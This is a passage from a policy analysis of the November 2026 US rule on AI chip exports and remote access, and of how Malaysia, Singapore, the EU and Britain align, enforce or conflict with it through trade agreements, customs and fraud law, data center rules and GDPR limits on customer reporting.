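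A host's controls could still help in individual cases. BIS reviews remote-access applications case by case, so an applicant could submit a host government's inspection report as evidence that its customers are genuine. BIS would have discretion over the result, and the host would have no right to have its work recognized. This is a much weaker incentive for a government to pay for inspectors than the diffusion rule's offer to double its allowance.

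The rule lets host states add many conditions of their own. The published terms of the US-company exclusion cover reporting but set no security standard for the building, and BIS removed its control on model weights in the same rule. If Indonesia required American operators to guard their server rooms and test their models for dangerous behavior, those requirements would overlap little with the US terms. Indonesia would have less freedom to welcome Chinese AI companies as large cloud customers, because an Indonesian permit would not replace the American licence.

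### The two bills in Congress

BIS relied on its existing powers for the November rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the EAR, gives BIS authority over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

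The bill would still matter even though BIS has acted without it. Under the November rule, BIS has to connect each rental to a shipment or transfer of chips, which works well for new hardware but less well for a cluster that has served the same customer for years. The bill would let BIS regulate the rental directly, and an operator would find it harder to argue in court that the bureau had exceeded its powers. Congress would also have endorsed the policy, so a later administration could not dismiss the narrowing of the 2009 opinion as its predecessor's mistake.

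The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a mechanism that can verify their location. Exporters would have to inform BIS if they learned that a chip had left its authorized location or that someone had tampered with it. BIS could then detect some smuggling without relying on the host state's customs service. Location checks would not solve the problem of remote rental, though, because a company in Beijing can use a chip in Johor without moving it.

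Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

### Reactions in Malaysia and the industry

Malaysia had much at stake, with nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, and it cooperated at first. On November 18, the day before the rule took effect, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how it would treat data center services for third parties. The ministry planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once it was officially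 informed of the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

The Malaysian government also promised to look into past shipments. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that customs and enforcement agencies would help.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer position on December 1, accepting the rule for American companies but rejecting limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His acceptance concedes little, because American companies are the ones that can avoid the new licence. The limits he rejected are central to the five-country requirement. Malaysia can keep approving data centers for Chinese, Singaporean or domestic investors,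 but it cannot supply them with Nvidia chips. He also acknowledged that Malaysia had to consider American investment in its semiconductor industry, which makes open defiance unlikely.

On the same day, Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the US controls properly because it lacked records of who was buying the chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he had asked Washington for the importers' names. Malaysia's own chip directive covers export, transit and transhipment, as MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* explains, so it would not by itself produce a list of importers. BIS will collect much of this information through licence applications and the monthly reports. US law generally keeps such information confidential, but the government can release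 it if it decides that doing so serves the national interest.

The US response to the request will show whether the two governments can make their controls complementary. Malaysian customs officers and police can enter a warehouse in Johor, and the United States has or will soon have the names of many buyers. If the United States shares those names, Malaysia can use them to look for missing chips. If it refuses, it may punish Malaysia for tolerating evasion that Malaysian officials had no good way to detect. Malaysia could also get the records without American help by requiring importers to register.

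By December 6, Anwar was calling the matter quite worrying but under control for now, and Johari and Amir were to assess the impact of the US chip export restrictions (Malaysiakini, *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions*, 2026).

The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls in Malaysia for guidance and support with the licensing process. Morrison Foerster advised the industry to comment on the threshold and on how operators should add up linked data centers. BIS has since published answers to frequently asked questions.

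BIS (2026) stated that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization, told TNW that this was unprecedented in their experience. A host government that wants the rule changed may therefore need to persuade officials outside BIS as well.

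## Malaysia and Singapore: host controls that mirror the American ones

Malaysia and Singapore cooperate with the US armed forces, but neither has a mutual defence treaty with the United States. In 2025, both acted against companies that used their territory to get around US chip controls. BIS still extended its licence requirement to both in November 2026. They are the clearest test so far of whether a host that supports American controls gets lighter treatment. The lack of a treaty does not explain the result, because BIS put Thailand, a treaty ally, on the same list.

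### Malaysia's directive on AI chips

Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, issued its chip rule on July 14, 2025, a week after reports that Washington might restrict chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand (Chee, 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*). The legal basis is section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" provision for goods not on Malaysia's list of controlled items. Under MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), anyone planning to send advanced AI chips out of or through Malaysia must give the ministry at least 30 days' notice if they know of, or have good reason to suspect, a link to a "restricted activity". The ministry then decides whether the shipment can go ahead with a permit.

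The list of chips closely follows the American one. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* notes that the main Malaysian category, 3U090, mirrors 3A090 in the EAR. Both use the same TPP formula and threshold of 4,800.

The list of restricted uses is much narrower. It covers activities that support weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, and transactions with anyone engaged in such work. On a plain reading, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), an exporter with no reason to suspect such a use does not have to notify anyone. A trader could then send H100s from Penang to a Chinese chatbot developer without breaking the Malaysian rule, although the shipment would need a licence under US law.

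The ministry described the rule more broadly, as covering all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance US chips, according to The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US-origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations*. In its guideline for industry, MITI also tells companies to submit an assessment form whenever a chip meets the technical specification, whatever its use. Officials may therefore be applying a stricter rule than the one in the directive. Cooperative companies would comply, but an accused smuggler could argue in court that section 12 never required notice.

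A permit application must include a re-export licence from the chip's country of origin, though the guideline's checklist asks for the American one only "if applicable". If BIS refuses a licence that US law requires, the exporter will presumably not get a Malaysian permit either. Malaysia thus uses its own officers and penalties to help enforce the American decision on these shipments.

A company that knowingly breaks section 12 faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (about $5 million). An individual faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million ringgit, or both. Unintentional breaches carry half those maximums. A single rack of 72 GB300 chips probably costs $3 million to $4 million, so the fine alone might not deter a large smuggler, but the prison term could.

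The directive also covers only chips that leave or pass through Malaysia. The table compares it with the US rules for a Malaysian company with no US parent.

| What the company does | US licence needed since November 2026? | Covered by the Malaysian directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Imports H100s from Taiwan for its data center | Yes | No |
| Sells them to another Malaysian company | Yes | No |
| Sends them on to China | Yes | Yes, if it suspects a weapons-related use; MITI's guideline asks for the form in any case |
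| Keeps them and rents 1,000 to a Chinese AI company | Yes | No |

The Malaysian rule duplicates only part of the US control on re-exports. No prosecution under it appears to have become public by early December 2026. The ministry's guideline lists sensible warning signs, such as buyers that are shell companies and an unusually large number of chips for a data center without a clear purpose. But officials cannot look for these without knowing who is buying, and the trade minister has admitted that they lack the records.

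Malaysia could have closed the gap in the wording by adding AI chips to its Strategic Items List, because exporters need a permit for anything on that list, whatever its use. In July 2025 the ministry called the directive a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the list. A year later, Malaysia's notification to the World Trade Organization, recorded in the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), still described them as "unlisted strategic goods".

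### The commitments in the trade agreement

Malaysia promised much more in the trade agreement it signed with the United States on October 26, 2025. Article 5.2 of the text, published by MITI as *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*, requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to ensure that its companies do not undermine them. Malaysia must also cooperate in restricting its nationals' dealings with organizations on the US Entity List and sanctions lists, and explore a system for screening foreign investment. The US trade representative's summary, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, uses much milder wording, mentioning only "cooperating on export controls and investment security".

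The United States promised little in return on export controls. If it decides that Malaysia is cooperating on shared security issues, it "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its own controls. Malaysia could meet every obligation in the article and still have no right to a licence. It is also unclear whether "in force" refers only to the controls that existed in October 2025 or also to later ones. If it includes later ones, Malaysia would have to align its law with the November 2026 rule that names the country as a diversion risk.

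Other articles could limit Malaysia's own conditions on data centers. The agreement bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to give access to source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there, but a regulator can still demand source code for a specific investigation or inspection. Malaysia could probably examine a particular AI system after an accident, but it might not be able to make every American developer hand over its code before using a Malaysian data center. The agreement also forbids import licensing that restricts US goods. A simple register of chip importers would probably be allowed, and chips made in Taiwan might not count as US goods.

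The agreement does not appear to be in force. The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) described it as unratified in June 2026. In July, the minister still wanted assessments and talks with members of parliament before a decision, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026) reports that on December 1 he was asking Washington to consider Malaysia's commitments under the agreement when setting new tariffs, which could reach 28 percent. American officials could reply that Malaysia has not yet bound itself to those commitments.

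### Singapore's use of its own fraud and customs law

Singapore has not copied the American chip list into its export law, which follows multilateral control regimes and United Nations sanctions. The US controls on AI chips are unilateral, so a shipment that breaks them is not automatically an offence under Singapore's export law. *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies* (2025), a circular Singapore Customs issued in April, tells businesses to take other countries' controls into account. It warns that the government will act against companies that use "fraudulent or dishonest practices" to evade controls that apply to them.

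By then Singapore had brought such a case. In February 2025, police and customs officers searched 22 locations and arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. Prosecutors put the value of the transactions at about $390 million. The government said the servers came from Dell and Supermicro, might contain Nvidia chips, and had gone from Singapore to Malaysia.

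Under this approach, prosecutors have to prove that someone deceived a supplier, which is a crime in Singapore whatever the goods are. They do not have to prove a breach of American law. US rules make such deception more likely to leave evidence, because suppliers ask buyers for written statements about the end user. But the approach does not work against a buyer who tells the supplier the truth, or a supplier who does not ask. It also does little about remote rental, since a data center can rent its chips to a Chinese customer without lying to anyone.

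Singapore's trade figures make the problem look larger than it is. In 2025, Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its chip sales revenue to Singapore, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there, according to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that sellers ship most of the rest directly to their final destinations, so those chips never enter the country. Companies often buy through an office in Singapore for a data center elsewhere. The gap alone is therefore not evidence of smuggling, but direct shipping means that Singapore's customs officers never see most of the chips sold through the city.

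### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based data center company that bought Nvidia chips. US officials suspect it helped divert chips to China, but no court is known to have ruled on this.

The two governments have confirmed much of the sequence of events. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after identifying possible diversion. Singapore's police and customs began looking into several companies in February 2025 and investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations in server purchases. In May, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and local officers inspected Megaspeed's goods and documents in Singapore. The US Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe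 Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, had committed offences related to the company. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing them inaccurate information, and Singapore barred her from returning. US officials also suspect her of spying for China, but Singapore did not investigate that suspicion. Singapore's inquiry into Megaspeed itself was still open in mid-November 2026, according to *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026).

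AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian authorities are investigating several entities linked to Megaspeed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) reports that MITI is also checking whether chips imported by a company called Speedmatrix left the country lawfully. If they left without the required notice or permit, the case could become the first real test of the 2025 directive.

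Washington's handling of the case is also disputed. Senior Democrats on two House committees asked the Commerce Department whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether officials had halted the inquiry. In its public statement, the Justice Department did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing.

The affair counts both for and against Singapore as a partner. A company under suspicion operated there, and Singapore has brought no known charges against it. But Singapore let American agents inspect the company on its territory, even though no program Singapore belonged to required this.

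### Power, water and land

Both hosts also set conditions unrelated to export control. Singapore, which has little land and few sources of renewable energy, stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with a competition for a small amount of capacity. In 2023 it provisionally awarded about 80 megawatts to four bidders, including the Chinese data center company GDS, Microsoft, and a consortium of the Australian operator AirTrunk and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner.

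In 2024 Singapore announced at least 300 megawatts of further capacity. It also wants data centers to reach a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or less. This is the facility's total energy use divided by the energy that its computing equipment uses, so a value of 1.3 means that cooling and other overheads add 30 percent. If the 300 megawatts had to cover these overheads as well, there would be room for about

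300,000 kW ÷ 1.3 ÷ 2 kW ≈ 115,000

Even if BIS granted every licence for GB300 chips across all the new sites, Singapore's electricity policy would still limit the growth of its data centers.

Malaysia has more room and has approved far more data centers. In 2024, the state of Johor, across the strait from Singapore, set up a committee to vet applications. The committee rejected nearly 30 percent of them in its first months, partly to protect water and power supplies. Johor later stopped approving the designs that use the most water. Since July 2025, large data centers in peninsular Malaysia have paid more for electricity under a new tariff.

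These conditions complement the American ones, because BIS does not consider local water or power supplies when it reviews a licence application. The two can still conflict. A company might win scarce capacity in Singapore and then fail to obtain chips for it. A Chinese company would be in the worst position, because it needs a US licence wherever it operates. An operator that gets its US licence first could lose time waiting for power while its chips become outdated.

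### How the two governments responded

Wong said on November 17, the day after BIS announced the rule, that Singapore's government could help with American checks on how companies there used their chips. He repeated that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. That day, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to US technology. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) adds that the two governments would keep in contact about the investigations involving Megaspeed and Supermicro. In a joint statement carried by Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026), two ministries said they were consulting affected companies.

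Malaysia asked Washington for the importers' names and asked data center operators not to deal with blacklisted Megaspeed entities. On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim refused to accept limits on non-American investors, but according to The Straits Times, he was talking about chips manufactured in Malaysia. He accepted a condition that American companies export the chips they make there only to the United States, but he would not stop Chinese companies from making chips there for their own market. He had already told President Trump this at the ASEAN summit in Manila. His refusal was therefore less of a challenge to the rule than it first appears, and neither position would help a Malaysian data center that needs Nvidia chips.

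### Weak controls, or no way to earn credit

One explanation for the November rule is that the hosts' controls were too weak for BIS to rely on. The evidence is strongest for Malaysia. Its directive, read literally, covers only weapons-related uses. Malaysian officials did not know who was importing the chips, and the government began reviewing past shipments only after BIS had acted. Singapore enforced its controls more actively, but its laws do not prohibit everything the American rules do. Neither country restricted remote access by Chinese companies, which was a main focus of the new rule.

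But BIS probably did not base its treatment of the five countries on the quality of their controls. Singapore had prosecuted people, investigated Megaspeed and admitted American inspectors, yet it received the same licence requirement as Indonesia and Brazil. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice. BIS also set no standard that a host could meet to leave the list. Even under the trade agreement with Malaysia, the United States may give credit for cooperation but does not have to.

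The directive may have helped delay US restrictions on Malaysia, which Washington was reportedly considering in July 2025 but did not impose for another 16 months. The evidence for this is weak, because the same reported plan covered Thailand, and restrictions there took just as long. Trade negotiations and the slow replacement of the AI diffusion rule could also explain the delay.

The two explanations are compatible and apply to the two countries in different degrees. Malaysia's controls had gaps that would have worried American officials. Singapore's case suggests that closing them would not have been enough to get better treatment, because the US had no procedure for rewarding stronger controls. The United Arab Emirates obtained better treatment in July 2026, but through direct negotiations, and BIS justified it mainly by military cooperation and investment.

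The talks on trusted access could still change this assessment. If BIS exempts Singaporean companies that accept inspections, host cooperation will have brought a definite benefit, though only after the restriction was imposed. Trump's remarks make a general exemption look less likely. On November 20 he said that the US was not allowing data centers to go to other countries "because China will take all of them", though he gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials.

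## The European Union: its own rules and a promise to match American ones

Most companies in the European Union can buy AI chips without a US licence. The AI diffusion rule would have ended this for 17 of the 27 member states, but BIS never enforced it. An operator in Frankfurt or Warsaw therefore usually has no licence conditions to meet. Its chips are still subject to the EAR, and the control on renting large clusters to Chinese AI companies also applies. But most of its everyday duties come from EU law.

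### Energy, water and cybersecurity

The Energy Efficiency Directive requires data center operators to report to a European database every year if a site's computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The reports cover information including energy and water consumption, renewable energy use and waste heat reuse. A site with little more than 250 GB300 chips, at nearly 2 kilowatts each, reaches the threshold. Operators of sites above 1 megawatt must also use their waste heat unless they can show that this is not technically or economically feasible.

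Apart from the duty on waste heat, the directive mainly requires operators to disclose figures. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposal for a new regulation, acknowledges that the directive gives operators no incentive to do better beyond transparency and reputation. The database would also be of little use to an export control officer, because operators do not have to report who their customers are or which chips they own.

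The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity overlaps more with American concerns. It requires data center and cloud providers to manage risks, including physical ones and weaknesses at their suppliers. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later. Fines for the most important companies can reach €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the directive covers companies that provide data center services to others, so an AI developer that builds a site only for its own training runs may fall outside that category, even though the model weights stored there could be worth more to a thief than anything in a commercial data center.

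The EU AI Act's duties for large models apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model, so they are not hosting conditions. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must test it, report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. A company that trains such a model in Texas and sells it in Italy has all these duties, including protecting its Texan data center. The duties do not apply if the company trains the model in Sweden but offers and uses it only in Japan. A European government that wanted safety tests for every frontier model trained on its territory would need a different law.

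### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, 2026. The European Parliament's research briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described it as a proposal on November 18. A week earlier, members of the Parliament had presented a report on reducing the EU's dependence on foreign cloud and AI providers, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). The Parliament and the member governments still have to agree on a text, and the Commission does not expect full operation before 2030.

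Parts of the proposal would make it easier to build data centers in Europe. Each member state would designate at least one "acceleration zone" where the authorities would have to decide on data center permits within 12 months. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years.

The more contentious part concerns foreign providers. Three companies from outside the EU control over 70 percent of the European cloud market, and the Commission worries that a foreign government could demand data from them or order them to cut off service. Cloud companies would therefore have to reach one of four "assurance levels" before selling to public bodies. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, describes the main terms.

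| Level | Main terms for a foreign-controlled provider |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps infrastructure and customer data in the EU, and guarantees that it need not report unexploited software flaws to a foreign government |
| 2 | Also keeps all staff and equipment for the service in the EU, prevents foreign access to customer data, and avoids exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls |
| 3 | Excluded, unless the Commission has recognized its home country |
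| 4 | Excluded |

These conditions apply to sales to governments. An American company could still run a data center in Spain for private customers without reaching any level, although the Commission could later require similar assessments from private companies in critical sectors.

William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* reports that about a fifth of public-sector workloads are expected to need level 2, and that a US provider might have to largely separate its European operations to reach it. According to ICLE, an American law and economics institute, the Commission estimates that about 10 percent of public-sector uses need the highest levels. If both figures hold, about 70 percent of public-sector work would remain at level 1, which American companies can reach.

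The proposed Act's wording on trade controls fits AI chips badly because its test depends on who controls the provider, while the EAR apply to the chip itself. Suppose Microsoft and a French cloud company each run a government service on Nvidia servers in Paris. Microsoft would have to shield its service from American trade controls to reach level 2. The French company would not face that test, yet its servers would be subject to the same US regulations, and BIS could restrict its next delivery just as easily. Separating Microsoft's European subsidiary from its parent would not change the legal status of the chips.

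ICLE argues that no provider of major AI services can credibly promise to be free of foreign governments and supply chains, which is certainly true of the hardware. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Warso (2026) make nearly the opposite complaint, that the proposal will probably preserve the status quo. Both could be right, because the strictest terms apply to a small part of the market.

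American providers could reach level 3 only if the Commission recognized the United States, which would be difficult under the proposed criteria. A recognized country must have no measures that oblige its cloud companies to apply sanctions or embargoes, unless those measures are also legitimate under EU or national law. It also must not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The United States appears to fail both tests because of its export controls. The exception could help if the EU adopted a control with the same content as an American one, because a company that obeyed the American control would then also be applying European policy.

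### The August 2025 commitment

The EU had already said that it planned to do something like this. In a joint statement on trade with the United States, published on August 21, 2025, the EU "intends to purchase at least $40 billion worth of US AI chips" (European Commission, *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework*, 2025). It also "plans" to work with Washington to align its technology security requirements with American ones and keep them aligned, to prevent leakage to "destinations of concern". Once the EU has done so, the United States "will endeavour to facilitate such exports". Both sides also commit to cooperate on export controls and investment screening.

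Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S., EU Announce Framework for Trade Agreement* calls the framework non-binding, which is consistent with its wording. The EU "intends" and "plans", while Washington will "endeavour". The statement sets an end date of 2028 for European energy purchases but no date for chip purchases. The German Marshall Fund noted that the wording on leakage was added to the chip commitment, and the South China Morning Post read "destinations of concern" as a reference to China, which the statement never names.

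At $3 million to $4 million for a rack of 72 GB300 chips, $40 billion would buy between 720,000 and 960,000 chips, which would need roughly 1.4 to 1.9 gigawatts of power. The EU's planned "AI gigafactories", publicly supported sites with about 100,000 chips each, could account for some of the purchases, but private companies will probably make most of them, and the Commission cannot order them to.

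The joint statement has led to little visible EU action on security. An update to the EU's list of controlled dual-use goods took effect in November 2025 and covered some advanced computing chips. It mostly carried out commitments that member states had made in multilateral control regimes, so it is weak evidence that the joint statement changed European policy. The EU does not appear to have adopted American-style security requirements for AI data centers or restricted the rental of chips to Chinese companies. There also appears to be no official count of chip purchases toward the $40 billion.

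Matching the American requirements is difficult partly because they kept changing. When the two sides issued the statement, BIS had already stopped enforcing its detailed security standards for data centers, and it had nothing comparable for ordinary buyers in Europe. Since November 2026, the obvious requirement to match has been the control on remote customers. A European version would need a law or a decision by member states, because the EU's existing export controls deal mainly with goods, software and technology that leave the Union.

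Washington also had little to offer in return. Most European buyers needed no licence in August 2025, and in November 2026 BIS formally removed the worldwide requirement without waiting for Europe to adopt anything. The EU could still ask for something more useful, such as an exemption from the remote-access control for operators supervised under an equivalent European rule. The joint statement doesn't promise that, but its phrase "facilitate such exports" is vague enough to include it.

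### Customer checks and the GDPR

American and European law are most likely to conflict over information about customers. European law does not prohibit as such the research into large customers and their owners that BIS expects under the November rule. At assurance level 2 and above, the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would itself require auditors to trace a cloud provider's shareholders up to the ultimate owners, as ComplexDiscovery points out.

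The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, but generally not information about companies. It therefore covers an individual shareholder's name, a director's passport or an employee's login record, but usually not a corporate customer's name, the location of its headquarters or the number of chips it rents.

An operator in Amsterdam can check who owns a customer and keep the file there. The GDPR requires a legal ground for this, and a legal obligation counts as one only if it comes from EU or national law, so an American requirement does not qualify. But the operator can probably rely on its legitimate interest in avoiding an export control violation, as long as it collects no more data than it needs and informs the people concerned.

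The harder problem is sending the information to the United States. A chip supplier may ask for it first. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to vet customers, obtain certificates about end users and look more closely at data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips, as Reed Smith reports. BIS may also ask for the information in a licence application. Its January 2026 rule on chips bound for China, published in the Federal Register (2026), requires applicants to list remote end users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is located in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. That rule does not govern shipments to Europe, but BIS could ask for a similar list from a European operator that applies for a licence to keep a large Chinese customer.

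Personal data may leave the EU only on one of the grounds in the GDPR. The simplest is an "adequacy decision", in which the Commission finds that the destination protects data well enough. The decision for the United States covers companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, but not BIS. An operator can therefore send an owner's name to a participating server supplier more easily than to BIS. But if the supplier's only role is to pass the name on to BIS, a European regulator might treat the arrangement as an attempt to avoid the rules.

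For a transfer straight to BIS, the operator would probably need one of the exceptions for specific situations. One is explicit consent, which is workable for three shareholders but not for 3,000 users, and which any of them can withdraw. Another covers important reasons of public interest, but EU or national law must recognize the interest. The last covers the operator's own compelling interests, but the transfers must not be repetitive and must concern few people, and the operator must notify the data protection authority. None of these exceptions suits a report that names users and is due every six months.

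Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court or authority's order to transfer personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. An operator may still send personal data to BIS if another of the GDPR's grounds for transfer applies, but a demand from BIS is not a sufficient reason to comply.

It is unclear whether Article 48 covers a licence condition. An operator could argue that BIS had not ordered anything, because the operator accepted the condition voluntarily to get the chips. A regulator could answer that the condition became compulsory once the operator accepted it, and that BIS can punish a breach. The question is less important because the operator needs a legal ground for the transfer either way.

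The following assessments are inferences from the GDPR's text, and assume that the operator has not promised its customers stricter confidentiality.

| What the operator discloses | Recipient | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| A corporate customer's name, headquarters and corporate parent | Supplier or BIS | Usually |
| The number of chips the customer rents and for how long | Supplier or BIS | Usually |
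| The name of an individual owner | Supplier in the Data Privacy Framework | Probably, if the supplier needs it for its own checks |
| The same name, once, in a licence application | BIS | Doubtful without the owner's explicit consent |
| Regular lists of individual users, or their login records | BIS | Probably not, without an agreement |
| Personal data in a customer's files or prompts | BIS | Almost never, without an agreement |

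The last row is the strictest because a cloud operator normally handles such data on its customer's behalf and may use it only as the customer instructs. This also limits how far the operator can monitor workloads to learn whether a customer is training a language model or ranking products, though it may be able to tell from power consumption and network traffic without opening any files. For files that contain no personal data, such as model weights, the EU's Data Act separately requires cloud providers to guard against foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law.

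An operator that makes an unlawful transfer risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If it withholds the information, it risks losing its supply of chips. A large American cloud company would probably worry a great deal about both, while a small European one might worry more about losing chips.

### How a licence or an agreement could settle it

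BIS could avoid most of the problem by asking for less information. The licence test depends on where companies have their headquarters, which an operator can usually report without naming anyone. If BIS needed to follow individual accounts over time, the operator could give each user a code and keep the key in Europe. Coded records would still be personal data for the operator, but they would expose people less, and BIS could ask for a name only when an account looked suspicious. A licence could also limit reporting to what local law permits, as the 2024 program for pre-approved data centers did when it excused applicants from listing customers where a "legal prohibition" prevented it.

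A national authority could also act as an intermediary. A German operator, for example, might send its full records to Germany's export control office, which would check them and tell BIS only whether the operator had complied. Letting American officials inspect the records in Frankfurt would not work as well, because showing personal data to a foreign official is also a disclosure. Under the German arrangement, however, BIS would have to trust a conclusion it could not verify.

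Only an international agreement would give operators much certainty about regular reports on individuals. The joint statement of August 2025 cannot provide it, because the statement is not binding and does not mention personal data. Air travel offers a useful precedent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States required airlines to hand over passenger records, so European carriers had to break either American or European law. The two sides negotiated an agreement that limits what American officials may do with the records and how long they may keep them. This took several attempts. The EU's highest court annulled the first version in 2006, and the present one dates from 2012. An agreement on data center customers would involve far fewer people, but it would also need the European Parliament's consent, and the Parliament might ask why Europeans should report their customers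 to enforce an American policy on China.

### Why the blocking statute does not apply

The EU's "blocking statute", Regulation 2271/96, forbids EU companies to comply with the American laws listed in its annex unless the Commission authorizes them to. The EU adopted it in 1996, fourteen years after the dispute over American controls on gas pipeline equipment, in response to US sanctions that penalized European companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. Companies must tell the Commission if the listed laws affect their interests, and they can sue in European courts to recover losses those laws cause them.

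The blocking statute covers only the laws listed in its annex, which deal with Cuba and Iran. The Commission last extended the list in 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran. Neither the EAR nor the Export Control Reform Act is on it. A Dutch operator that turns away a Chinese AI company because of the November rule therefore does not violate the statute, though it may still be liable for breach of contract.

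German law forbids residents to declare that they will take part in a boycott of another country, except where the United Nations, the EU or Germany has also imposed sanctions. An operator in Frankfurt might break this rule by assuring its American supplier in writing that it would never serve a Chinese company. A promise to follow the export rules for particular chips is probably safer, since it leaves the operator free to do other business with China.

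The Commission could add the American chip controls to the annex, subject to objection by the Parliament or the member governments. Operators could then face the kind of dispute that arose in 2018, when Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with the German branch of an Iranian bank under US sanctions. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that a company in this position may have to prove that it did not end the contract to comply with American law, but that a court must also weigh whether keeping the contract would cause the company disproportionate losses. A data center operator could argue strongly that its losses would be disproportionate if it stood to lose its only source of advanced chips. Listing the controls would also prohibit European companies from following the kind of requirements that the EU said in August 2025 it planned to adopt.

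## Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea: hosts that mostly need no licence

Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea are in much the same position as most EU members. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists all four in group A:5 and none in a D group in its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. They are also not among the five countries that BIS added in November 2026. On Morrison Foerster's reading of the rule, an ordinary buyer in Sydney or Osaka can therefore import a rack of GB300 chips without asking BIS for permission.

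The control on renting large clusters to Chinese companies still applies in all four countries, and a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence to receive the chips itself, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

No one else needs a licence, so no licence conditions apply, even to very large orders. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply about 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and four Korean business groups, more than five times the number of H100s that the diffusion rule would normally have allowed a country like Poland. Any requirement for guards, access logs or incident reports at these sites will generally have to come from the host state.

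### Britain's data center bill

Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024 but set no minimum requirements for their security or resilience. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would introduce such requirements. According to the UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, the bill would cover data centers with a rated IT load (the power supplied to the installed computing equipment in normal operation) of at least 1 megawatt. The threshold would be 10 megawatts for "enterprise" data centers, which serve only their owner. A little over 500 GB300 chips would reach the lower threshold, and a little over 5,000 would reach the higher one.

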